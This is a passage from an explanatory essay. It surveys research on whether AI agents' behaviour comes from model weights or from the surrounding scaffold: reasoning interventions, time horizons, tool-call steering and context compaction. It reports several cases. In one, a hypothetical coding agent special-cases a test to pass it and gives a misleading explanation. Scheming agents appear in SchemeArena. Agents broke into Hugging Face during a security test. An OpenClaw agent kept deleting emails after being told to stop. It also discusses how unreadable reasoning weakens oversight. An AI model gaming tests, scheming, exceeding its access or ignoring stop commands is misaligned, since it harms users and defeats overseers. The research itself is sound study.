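| Direction commands (Lin and colleagues) | A fixed text that did not fit the scene | F1 72.14% | F1 11.84% |
| Direction commands (Lin and colleagues) | The model's own text with directions randomly reversed | F1 72.14% | F1 16.80% |
| Path to a target (Lin and colleagues) | A fixed text that did not fit the scene | Average error 1.83 m | Average error 2.00 m |
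| Robot arm (Trinh and colleagues) | Nothing | 93.0% success | 92.7% success |
| Robot arm (Trinh and colleagues) | The plan with a different object named | 93.0% success | 87.0% success |
| Robot arm (Trinh and colleagues) | Shuffled text | 93.0% success | 95.5% success |

F1 combines the share of the model's commands that were right with the share of the required commands that it gave, so it is not a success rate. The fall from 72.14% to 11.84% is still large, and the second row makes it easier to interpret. In that row, the text described the actual scene and only its directions were wrong, but the model mostly followed them.

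This shows that the conclusion of the reasoning controls the command, but not that the model needed the reasoning to reach that conclusion. Someone who knows a phone number by heart may still read it off a note, and will dial the wrong number if somebody has changed the note. The path task supports this interpretation, because the same false text added only 17 cm to the average error there. The model can copy a word like "left" from the text into a command, but it probably has to get the positions of the points along a path from the image.

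Lin and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning contributed to each decision. They compared the probability of the correct decision given the reasoning $r$ with its probability given meaningless filler $\tilde r$ of the same length:

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v,p,r) - \log p(d \mid v,p,\tilde r)$$

where $d$ is the decision, $v$ the image and $p$ the prompt. The average was 1.81 for direction commands and 0.09 for paths. With natural logarithms, the reasoning made the correct command about six times as probable as filler did, but the correct path only about 1.1 times.

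Written reasoning could control a model's commands without improving them. Lin and colleagues tested three models of the same design, each from a different stage of training. Writing out the reasoning raised the weakest model's F1 from 63.73% to 68.89%, but lowered the middle model's from 70.40% to 69.13% and the strongest model's from 73.49% to 72.14%. With more concise and better organised reasoning, the strongest model reached 73.85%, slightly above its score without reasoning.

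They then had the model act first and explain afterwards. A strongest-stage model trained this way reached 74.50%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effects of training and order. In a cleaner comparison, a single model trained on both orders scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it acted first. An explanation written after a command cannot have caused it, but training on explanations may have improved the model's weights. In a separate test with a robot arm, a model without reasoning succeeded in 62.0% of tasks, one that reasoned first in 67.1%, and one that acted first and then explained in 69.2%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that training on reasoned examples improved the prompt actions.

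Trinh and colleagues replaced the plan with an empty one in a model trained to write plans. They ran 50 episodes for each of twelve combinations of task group and random seed. The model succeeded in 93.0% of episodes with its plan and 92.7% with an empty plan. With heavy noise added to the camera images, the rates were 92.7% and 91.2%. In both conditions, an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. The model had not seen empty plans in training, and Trinh and colleagues note that a model trained to skip its plan might do better.

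Yet naming the wrong object in the plan lowered success by six points. So the model can do nearly as well without a plan, but when there is one, its content has some influence. Shuffling the text did no harm, which suggests that the model uses individual words but makes little use of their order. The paper reports no margin of error for the two altered plans, so the small rise to 95.5% with shuffled text means little.

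### Why the designs give different answers

Removing the written reasoning tests whether the model needs it, while replacing it tests whether the model follows it. These tests correspond to the two directions of activation patching. In both cases, if the model can reach the same action by a second route, the experiment can miss what the first route does. For example, a model that can choose a good action from the prompt alone may do just as well without its reasoning, but choose a bad action when false reasoning overrides that choice.

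The kind of replacement also matters. Lin and colleagues reversed the words that named the decision, whereas Liu and colleagues inserted parts of a random passage. A short part may end before it recommends anything. The agent's long prompt, which already recorded what it had done, could also influence its choice. In the driving task, the model had an image, a prompt and a clear verbal instruction that appeared to be its own writing.

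The outcome measures differ too. Every wrong direction command lowers the F1 score, but a robot arm that starts towards the wrong object can sometimes correct itself before the episode ends. Most of these tasks also need little planning, and Lin and colleagues list their own tasks' short horizon as a limitation. According to the theory, written steps should matter most in long searches, so a pick-and-place task that a model can do from a single image will not show this effect.

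### Reasoning over many turns

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) used a harder setting in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. Teams of three copies of a model explore, craft tools, trade and fight in a simulated world. Some jobs require two or three agents to act at the same moment, or one agent to start something and another to finish it shortly afterwards. At each step an agent can write reasoning, a message to its teammates and a private note, and must choose one action. Scores are percentages of the highest possible reward, with separate scores for coordinated jobs and everything else.

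On the hardest setting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5 for coordination with full reasoning and 9.7 with the least reasoning its interface allows. Its score on other tasks fell from 13.8 to 10.3. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model from Google, can run with reasoning switched off completely. Its coordination score then fell from 8.8 to 5.5, and its score on other tasks fell from 7.3 to 4.6. Scores were low even with full reasoning, but unlike the robot arm, these agents clearly did worse with less reasoning or none.

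The notes suggest why. When Gemini reasoned fully, about one note in eight contained a plan with numbered turns, such as moving west on turn 10 and handing over wood on turn 11. With minimal reasoning, such plans almost disappeared, and the average note shrank from 207 characters to 69. Gemma's notes instead grew from 153 to 228 characters, and the share with words such as "will" or "next" rose from 36.6% to 73.9%. Gemma seems to have moved some of its planning into the notes, though not enough to prevent the loss. Switching off the reasoning therefore doesn't remove all written reasoning if the scaffold lets the model write elsewhere.

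The experiments so far discarded the reasoning after each step. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested what happens when a model keeps it. Their models had conversations with a goal, such as persuading someone to donate to a charity or buying an item cheaply. In one condition, the model's messages took the form of tool calls and the other person's replies came back as tool results, with all earlier reasoning still in the text. Simulated partners played the other side. The results for Qwen3.8-Flash separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of the format:

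| Outcome | No reasoning | Reasoning discarded each turn | Reasoning kept | Reasoning kept, tool format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a social goal | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support, overall (0–4) | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Average donation (of $2) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The buyer's margin is 1 if the buyer pays its own target price and 0 if it pays halfway between its target and the seller's. Keeping the reasoning improved only this outcome. The averages for the other three were slightly lower than when the scaffold discarded the reasoning, two of them by about as much as results varied between repeats. The tool format improved all four outcomes.

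The tool format also reduced the number of reasoning tokens per decision by 42.0% to 81.5% compared with reasoning in ordinary conversation, across both models and all four kinds of conversation. This may be because developers now train models heavily on long tasks with tools, and the format brings out habits from that training. Chen and colleagues see the effect as an extension of the models' skill with tools, but they did not look inside the networks. Whatever the cause, the amount of reasoning an agent writes is a poor guide to how effectively it pursues a goal.

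Longer reasoning also gives repeated runs more chances to diverge, because the program draws each token at random. Suppose a model has to build a tower exactly $y^*$ cm high, and on a given run it reaches $y$. Its average squared error over many runs has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-y^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[y]-y^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over runs, and variance measures the scatter around that average. A model that always builds 2 cm too high has a mean squared error of 4 cm², all of it from bias. A model that builds 2 cm too high half the time and 2 cm too low the other half has the same mean squared error, all of it from variance. The share of error that comes from variance is one way to measure how incoherent the errors are. This share should be low for a system that steadily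 pursues a wrong goal.

Variance's share of the error can rise even when the runs are no more scattered. If longer reasoning cut the squared bias from 9 to 1 and left the variance at 1, the share would rise from 10% to 50%. A constant error can also come from a false belief or a fixed habit rather than a wrong goal. Liu and colleagues used a simpler check on consistency, having each model choose its prompt action several times in the same situation. When these choices agreed with one another, the reasoned action also tended to match them.

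### How much a model can do without writing

If a model can solve long problems in a single forward pass, researchers will learn little from removing or reading its written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt measured this ability in Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* by having the model answer easy mathematics problems immediately. He used a method from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which relates a model's success to how long people need for the same task. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt had no timings from actual people, so he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would take on each problem. The estimates seemed reasonable to him, but he would have preferred to correct them with human data.

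*Think Fast* (2026) extended the method to 43 benchmarks in many fields. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of less than 0.01 minutes. For GPT-5.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 62 minutes, so wide that the benchmarks can hardly locate the horizon of the strongest models. These models solve nearly all the easiest tasks, and they also do well on some that take people a long time for reasons that don't apply to a machine. One such task is to judge a long record of another AI system's actions. People need 50 to 270 minutes, presumably in large part to read the record, while a model takes in the whole text at once.

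Human time is therefore a doubtful measure of how much thinking a task requires. *Think Fast* also sorted the questions by the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote to answer them. Success without reasoning was very closely related to this number. The token count is a more natural measure for a network with a fixed number of layers, though a long answer may contain many steps that could run in parallel.

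Averages across benchmarks can hide some very short tasks that remain hard for models. In the comments on *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the paper's summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader described a countdown in which the model has to replace every multiple of 7 with another word. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 does not do this reliably, even below 100. A person would find the countdown easy, and a few written tokens per number would probably fix the errors. The same reader recalled other work by Greenblatt in which models struggled to retrieve several facts and combine them in one pass.

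These measurements matter for safety because people who oversee AI systems often rely on the written reasoning to catch dangerous plans. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they could not do this if a model reasoned extensively without writing it down. Models that reason this way might also drift further from human patterns of thought.

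Developers can also measure how much hidden sequential computation an architecture permits, though a trained model may use less. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who take the longest path through a system's computation that does not pass through something people can read. If people can read the chain of thought, each written token ends such a path, so the number of layers limits its length in an ordinary transformer. A design that runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes or acts allows longer paths. One of the robot models that Trinh and colleagues tested works this way. It repeats a step twelve times in its internal vectors and produces no written plan that anyone could read or replace.

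### Causing an action and reporting it

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. Chains of thought are often unfaithful, and Liu and colleagues cite two studies with examples. In a 2023 study by Turpin and others, models gave explanations that left out the features behind their decisions. A 2025 study by Arcuschin and others found similar cases with ordinary prompts, including some explanations that seemed to justify an answer the model had already reached.

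Written reasoning can influence an action without fully explaining it. Suppose a coding agent sees a comment in a file that reveals the result a test expects. It writes that the leap-year rule needs a special case for the year 2000, then adds one that returns the expected result. Replacing "2000" with "1900" in the reasoning might change the edit, which would show that the reasoning influences it. But the reasoning is misleading because it omits the comment, which is the main reason for the edit, and a replacement test would not detect this.

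In the price negotiations that Chen and colleagues examined, models that reasoned in ordinary conversation and models that used the tool format both wrote about leaving room to bargain, but those using the tool format opened with lower offers. Since both groups wrote down the same consideration, something else must have contributed to the difference in their offers.

If the text only reported a finished decision, we would expect that decision to be present in the network before it starts writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how much of the coming text a probe can predict from the network's internal vectors. At each position in a chain of thought, the probe predicted up to eight tokens ahead, and a prediction counted as correct if the right token was among its top five. In general, the vectors held little information about later steps. Probes could predict further ahead only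 on tasks with a regular pattern, such as checking whether a string has an even number of ones. They also could not reliably predict the length of the reasoning on common-sense questions, which is evidence against the network having a detailed plan at the outset.

These results don't rule out an early decision. A model's answer may be fixed before the words that will justify it, and the probes tested for the words. The vectors may also hold a plan in a form that these probes could not read. In ALFWorld, the growing agreement between prompt actions and reasoned actions suggests that many actions are predictable before the first word of reasoning. A model's next action may well be settled before it has a plan for finishing the task.

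A practical way to test whether written reasoning directs an agent's actions is to examine one claim at a time. For example, an agent might write, "The billing module uses this date, so I will check it before I finish." An experimenter could first force the next action without this sentence, then replace "billing" with the name of another module in the same program, and finally restore the original sentence but remove the evidence for it from the prompt. If the agent checks billing in the first two cases, the sentence only reports a choice made elsewhere. If the agent checks the newly named module instead, the sentence directs the action, even if the agent would have checked billing without it. If the agent checks billing only when the sentence is present, it relies on the text to follow its plan. The third change tests whether the agent still uses the evidence after writing the sentence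 or simply does what the sentence says.

Removing or replacing different sentences in the same chain of thought can have different effects on an agent. Sentences about routine steps are the most likely to only report what the agent would do anyway, since training has had many chances to make it take those steps immediately. Intermediate results that the model can't compute in one forward pass must affect what follows, because later steps need them. Between these two cases are sentences that only restate a choice, but editing them can still change what the agent does.

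## Tests and field reports on tools, instructions and the surrounding program

An agent's own reasoning is only part of the text it works from. Researchers can also alter the instructions, tool descriptions and tool results that the scaffold supplies, or move the same model into a different program. These changes should affect the agent's behaviour more if its aims and plans lie mostly in the loop than if they lie mostly in the model's weights.

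### The case for the loop, and the reply

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued for the loop in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They define a language agent as a program that keeps its goals, observations and plans as sentences and uses a language model to reason with them. In the calendar repair, the programmer's request would work like a desire and the output of the failed test like a belief. The language model connects the two, but a person can read and edit both as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents are safer than agents that get their goals from reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He preferred agents that combine many small, understandable steps by language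 models to equally capable systems trained as one opaque whole.

The reply is that developers now use reinforcement learning to train the model on the whole loop, rewarding the tool calls that lead to a finished job. After enough of this training, the model no longer needs to be told to run the tests before it edits the code. This account fits with Anthropic's removal of most of Claude Code's standing instructions, and with Liu and colleagues' finding that training on reasoned examples also improved the actions that models took without reasoning.

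Beren Millidge made part of this reply in a 2024 essay that he labelled "shower thoughts". He noted that increasingly elaborate scaffolds had not made agents reliable, and suspected that the model inside them was the limit. He argued that people gain little from courses on how to think, and that experts rely on well-practised tricks that they fit to the situation. He therefore expected more from models that learn successful behaviour directly from an environment than from a better-designed loop. He thought it would be difficult to get fast and reliable feedback. Automatic checks now provide it for code and mathematics.

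All this is better evidence about skill than about aims. A model can learn from thousands of repairs how to fix a calendar library without acquiring the aim of fixing this particular library, which it knows only from the prompt. But training might also give it a general aim, such as making tests pass, and the prompt would then only fill in the details.

### When a model calls a tool

At every turn, an agent either calls a tool or answers in words. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Because the model opens every tool call with a special marker, the probability of that marker as the first token of the reply measures how likely the model is to call a tool. The researchers switched off the written reasoning, so the model makes the choice in a single forward pass.

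Gong and colleagues' main prompts contained a programming task and one tool, which writes a file. The fixed text around the task consisted of role instructions, a description of the tool and its inputs, and a format template that explains how to write a call. Only the first word of the request varied. It was an action word like "write" or "save", an analysis word like "discuss" or "explore", or a neutral word like "consider" or "handle". They then removed parts of the fixed text and averaged the probability of a call over 200 tasks.

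| Text around the request | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length instead of the tool description | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| None | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

Without any of the fixed text, the probability that the model would start a tool call after a neutral request was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Directly asking it to write the code did not raise this noticeably. The same weights therefore start a tool call almost always or practically never, depending on a few lines that the scaffold supplies.

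The zero refers only to one marker in one position, and removing the format template also removes that marker from the prompt. The model could still write the requested code in an ordinary answer or ask someone to save a file. The result shows that the model needs the template text to start a call in the right form, but it doesn't show whether the model is less inclined to do the job.

With the template alone, the model started a call almost every time, even when the request was to discuss the code and the prompt described no tool it could use. A system that chose calls for their effects would have little reason to do this. The behavior looks more like a habit from training, where instructions about the format of tool calls usually came before tool calls.

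Removing the tool description made calls more likely for both kinds of request, but the shorter prompt accounts for part of this. The row with irrelevant text is a fairer comparison because it keeps the prompt the same length. Compared with that row, the real description raised the probability of a call from 0.73 to 0.85 for neutral requests and lowered it from 0.16 to 0.004 for analysis requests. So the description mainly helps the model distinguish requests the tool can serve from those it can't.

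A second experiment supports this. When the only tool wrote files, the model called it for 4% of requests that began with "review" and 100% of those that began with "write". When the tool submitted reviews instead, the figures were 100% and 34%. This suggests that the model's choice depended on what the tool would do, which is roughly what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. However, the second tool had "review" in its name, so simple word matching could produce the same result. Tools with meaningless names and clear descriptions would be a better test.

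### A direction that turns calls on and off

Gong and colleagues also looked for the choice inside the network. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the request word and patched activations from the action prompt into the run on the analysis prompt. In the early layers, the patch had an effect at the request word. By layer 24 of 36, the effect had moved to the last position of the prompt, where the network predicts the first token of its reply. Patching the single activation vector at that position produced a tool call for every analysis prompt in the test.

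They then averaged the difference between the two vectors over 300 pairs,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{action}} - h_i^{\text{analysis}}\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt. Adding $\mu$ to that vector in 200 new analysis prompts changed the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it in the matching action prompts changed the rate from 100% to 0%.

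The network's raw score for the marker, before conversion to a probability, averaged 25.11 for analysis prompts and 32.28 for action prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding $\mu$ raised the average for analysis prompts by 7.39 (1.03 times the gap), and subtracting it lowered the average for action prompts by 7.48 (1.04 times the gap). A single direction therefore accounts for the whole average difference. Random vectors of the same length mostly had little effect, although in one control test, adding one at this layer started a call in 18.7% of analysis prompts.

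The starting rates are 0% and 100% because the researchers kept only pairs in which the request word changed the outcome. Their tests in other settings are better evidence of how general the direction is. After they adjusted its length, the same direction turned calls on and off in every test with tools for searching the web, querying a database and sending email. They also tried it, without adjustment, in the middle of long customer-service conversations for a phone company, where the model had between 16 and 43 tools. Adding it started a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have answered in words, but subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of the calls that the model would have made. Evidently, other things in a long conversation history can also lead to a tool call.

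Directions in six other models worked the same way on pairs of prompts, though some carried over less well. In customer-service conversations, adding the direction started a tool call at 92% of such points in a Mistral model and at 7.5% in one of the smaller Qwen models.

Gong and colleagues found that the difference between the two kinds of prompt came mostly from analysis requests suppressing tool calls. They approximated the output of the network's MLPs as a sum of many separate features. In layers 20 to 23, features that were more active for analysis requests contributed almost twice as much to the difference as features that were more active for action requests, and most of the important ones made a call less likely. Switching off five of the 655,360 features raised the rate of calls for analysis prompts from 0% to 25.5%.

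Gong and colleagues conclude that the fixed text makes the model tend to call tools, and that a request for analysis suppresses this tendency while a request for action leaves it largely unchanged. However, in one of their controls, where the prompt contained a task but no request word, the model called a tool only 32.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for neutral words and 100% for action words. Part of the tendency therefore comes from the request itself.

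The direction works like a switch. It starts a call whether the tool searches the web or sends an email, so it does not represent what the call is for. An agent's goal would have to favour some calls over others because of their results. Gong and colleagues measured only whether a call begins, not whether the model picks the right tool, fills in its inputs correctly or finishes the job, which is where a goal would have to make a difference. But the study does show how the two sides of the dispute fit together in the small decision to start a call, since training put the switch into the weights, and the scaffold's text and the user's request set it.

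### One model in different programs

Another way to separate the model from the loop is to run the same model in different programs. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, because critics suspected that METR's simple scaffolds made models look weaker than they were. ReAct lets the model take an action, shows it the result and repeats. Triframe has the model advise on strategy before each action, propose several actions in parallel and rate them, then executes only the highest-rated one. Claude Code and Codex come with much longer instructions, and their developers had tuned them for their own models.

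Hubinger and colleagues noted that programmers can write search into a system by hand, and Triframe is an example. It compares options and picks the best one in ordinary, readable code. If the loop were the main source of an agent's ability, we would expect this search to make a clear difference.

METR could not establish that the choice of surrounding program made a difference. To allow for chance, it resampled its results at random many times and counted how often each program came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Claude Code's result hardly changed with four times as many tokens. Preliminary measurements suggested that GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 with ReAct, so Triframe's hand-written search may help one model and hinder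 another.

The comparison could have missed moderate differences. METR suspects that small changes to the commercial programs, such as telling the model not to give up early, would have improved their results somewhat. The tasks also ran without human input, whereas people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively. This may explain why GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though no user was there to reply.

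Some other failures show how text from the loop can steer a model badly. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, noticed only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Claude Code's instructions encourage to-do lists, and METR wonders whether the model has a strong drive to tick items off and an aversion to unticking them. If so, the failure combined a list from the loop with a drive in the model's weights. This is METR's impression from reading runs, and it gives no count for the simpler scaffolds.

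The difference was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard program, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a program that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

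These results are compatible with METR's. METR's programs differ mainly in their instructions and in how they organise calls to the model, while the two ARC programs differ in what information the model still has late in a game. Suppose the model learns on move 5 that a blue tile opens a door. If that discovery is missing from its input on move 200, even a very capable model can recover it only by trying the tile again. A loop can therefore add a great deal by keeping the right information available, but may add little if it only rearranges the same information.

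The 37-point difference shows that part of Astra's performance depends on the program around it. It does not settle whether the loop is the agent, because an agent can also do worse when it loses a tool, as a detective would without her notebook. To show where the plan comes from, an experimenter would have to change what the program stores and then check whether the moves follow the stored plan or the model's own reconstruction.

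### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how much agents can do is METR's time horizon, the measure that Greenblatt adapted for models that answer without written reasoning. It comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$. In the standard model this curve has the form

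$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $H$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success declines with length. Take an invented agent with a horizon of 2 hours and $\beta = 1$. It should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could work on them at once. The 50% success rate also does not apply evenly to every task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3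 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks. The result for that model can therefore only be given as at least 16 hours.

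The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimates for individual models. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

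Equal steps on the chart may also represent unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

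Even with these corrections, the horizon would not measure agent structure. METR always tests a model together with a scaffold, so the result describes the whole loop. METR also scores only whether each task was completed, so, like the other behavioural scores, the horizon does not show whether the system followed well-rehearsed routines or compared plans.

A longer horizon does not have to mean better planning either. An agent that follows a fixed routine and has a 1% chance of ruining the job at each step will get through 69 steps about half the time. If that chance falls to 0.5%, it will get through 138 steps about half the time. Its horizon has doubled, at least for tasks made up of such steps, although it still chooses its actions in the same way. A model might also improve because it knows more programming libraries or notices more of its own errors.

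The task set limits the conclusions further. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. If he is right, the chart exaggerates what agents can do at work, but the lower figures would be no better evidence of the agents' internal structure.

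In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task requiring judgement, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

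The gap is what one would expect if reinforcement learning had built skills mainly where a program can check the result. Searching well requires a way to recognise a good result. An agent could thoroughly compare a hundred designs for a test and still choose a useless one because it has a poor idea of what makes a test useful. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that models only have habits and cannot search.

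Time horizons can also roughly show how much ability remains without the loop or the written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the tasks from *Think Fast*, where the model has to answer immediately, and estimates Astra's 50% horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, had given a median forecast that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra did much better than earlier models on puzzles and on tasks where one lookup depends on the result of another.

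This supports the view that ability is moving into the weights, and faster than expected. Dividing METR's horizons by these figures would not give the loop's contribution, because the tasks differ and Astra solves nearly all the tasks in *Think Fast*.

### Assigned goals and stated motives

Experimenters can more easily test whether the goal comes from the text or from the weights when they control the text. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary jobs with tools in 400 scenarios and varied the circumstances. In some versions, the instructions assigned a long-term goal beyond the job. Assigning a goal this way increased agents' covert pursuit of such goals more than any other factor in the study.

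The result fits the view that agents largely take their goals from the text. The weights may also contribute, because the models sometimes behaved this way even with no assigned goal. The choice of scenarios may have favoured the result too, since Ruan and colleagues kept only those in which at least one model schemed when first tested with a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it.

Reports on agents outside such experiments are much harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of computer security skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR examined what the agents had done and written in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

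Attributing this motive to the agents helps predict their behaviour. Agents that want to understand a scoring program may look for it in other tests too, even when there are no answers to steal. In Dennett's sense, the motive is a good description if such predictions come true. Even then, METR's evidence could not have shown a goal inside the network.

Several causes could have produced the same record. The instructions may have made the score important, in which case the motive came from the prompt. Reinforcement learning may have given the model a lasting tendency to find out how it earns its scores, which any agent with the same weights would share. The agents also exchanged messages, so one may have suggested the idea and the others may have adopted it. In each case, an agent could write that it needs to understand the scoring. As the experiments with altered reasoning showed, it could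 also write this about an action it would have taken anyway.

Investigators could separate some of these causes by rerunning the same model under changed conditions. If the agents no longer focused on the scoring program when they could not exchange messages, the idea probably spread through their messages. If a single agent looked for a scoring program during a job whose instructions mentioned no score or test, the model's weights would be the more likely source.

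## What memory and context compaction do to a goal

A coding agent rereads the programmer's request at every step, because the scaffold sends the history with each call. Its goal can therefore last through many hours of work even if nothing inside the network carries it from one call to the next. Once the history outgrows the context window, the goal lasts only if a program or a model copies it into the new text, or if the agent finds it again in a file. Researchers can use these long jobs as experiments, checking which aims and rules the agent still follows after part of the text disappears.

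### Notes, retrieval and compaction

A note on disk helps an agent only once it is back in the model's context. The scaffold can load a fixed file at the start of every session, or the model can call a tool that opens the file. The model will probably open the file only if something in its current context suggests it, such as a line that mentions the file.

With many notes, the system also has to find the right one. A common method turns every note and the current question into vectors and returns the notes whose vectors are closest to the question's. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested this method on up to 10,000 invented drug measurements, and it led to the right answer every time. But when the documents were nearly identical except for one value, the right one came first only 20% of the time. Retrieval by similarity can also miss rules. "Ask before deleting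 anything" does not resemble the question "which files does nobody use?", so a search using that question may not return the rule.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scaffold can compact the history by keeping some pieces whole and dropping others, such as old tool results, or by having a model write a summary. Claude Code combines the two methods.

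Most scaffolds store the full transcript, but each new compaction starts from the previous summary, so later summaries normally can't restore what an earlier one left out. Starting from the transcript every time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to summarize an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time.

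### One rule and one summary

Suppose the programmer asks the agent to remove everything the calendar library no longer uses, and adds, "Ask before deleting anything." The model finds 30 files that no other file uses and lists them for the programmer. While it waits for an answer, it simplifies the remaining code, and the test results fill the context window. The scaffold then asks for a summary. The model writes that the goal is to remove unused code, that six modules are finished, that 30 files are unused, and that the next step is to remove them.

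The summary describes the work correctly, but it omits the rule and turns a proposal into the next step of the plan. The next forward pass starts from a plan to remove 30 files, so a command that deletes them is a natural continuation. The agent still has its task, but with the rule in its input, the same model would probably have asked before deleting the files.

Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant built on language models, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. When it started deleting emails,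 Yue wrote "Do not do that" and told it to stop twice more in the next two minutes, but it continued.

This explanation is Yue's, and she was not certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted instructions to be proactive from the agent's files and thought she might have missed some. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages. One possible reason is that the model could not read them while it was deleting emails. In the loop that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the scaffold accepts a new user message only after the model has stopped calling tools, and OpenClaw may have worked the same way.

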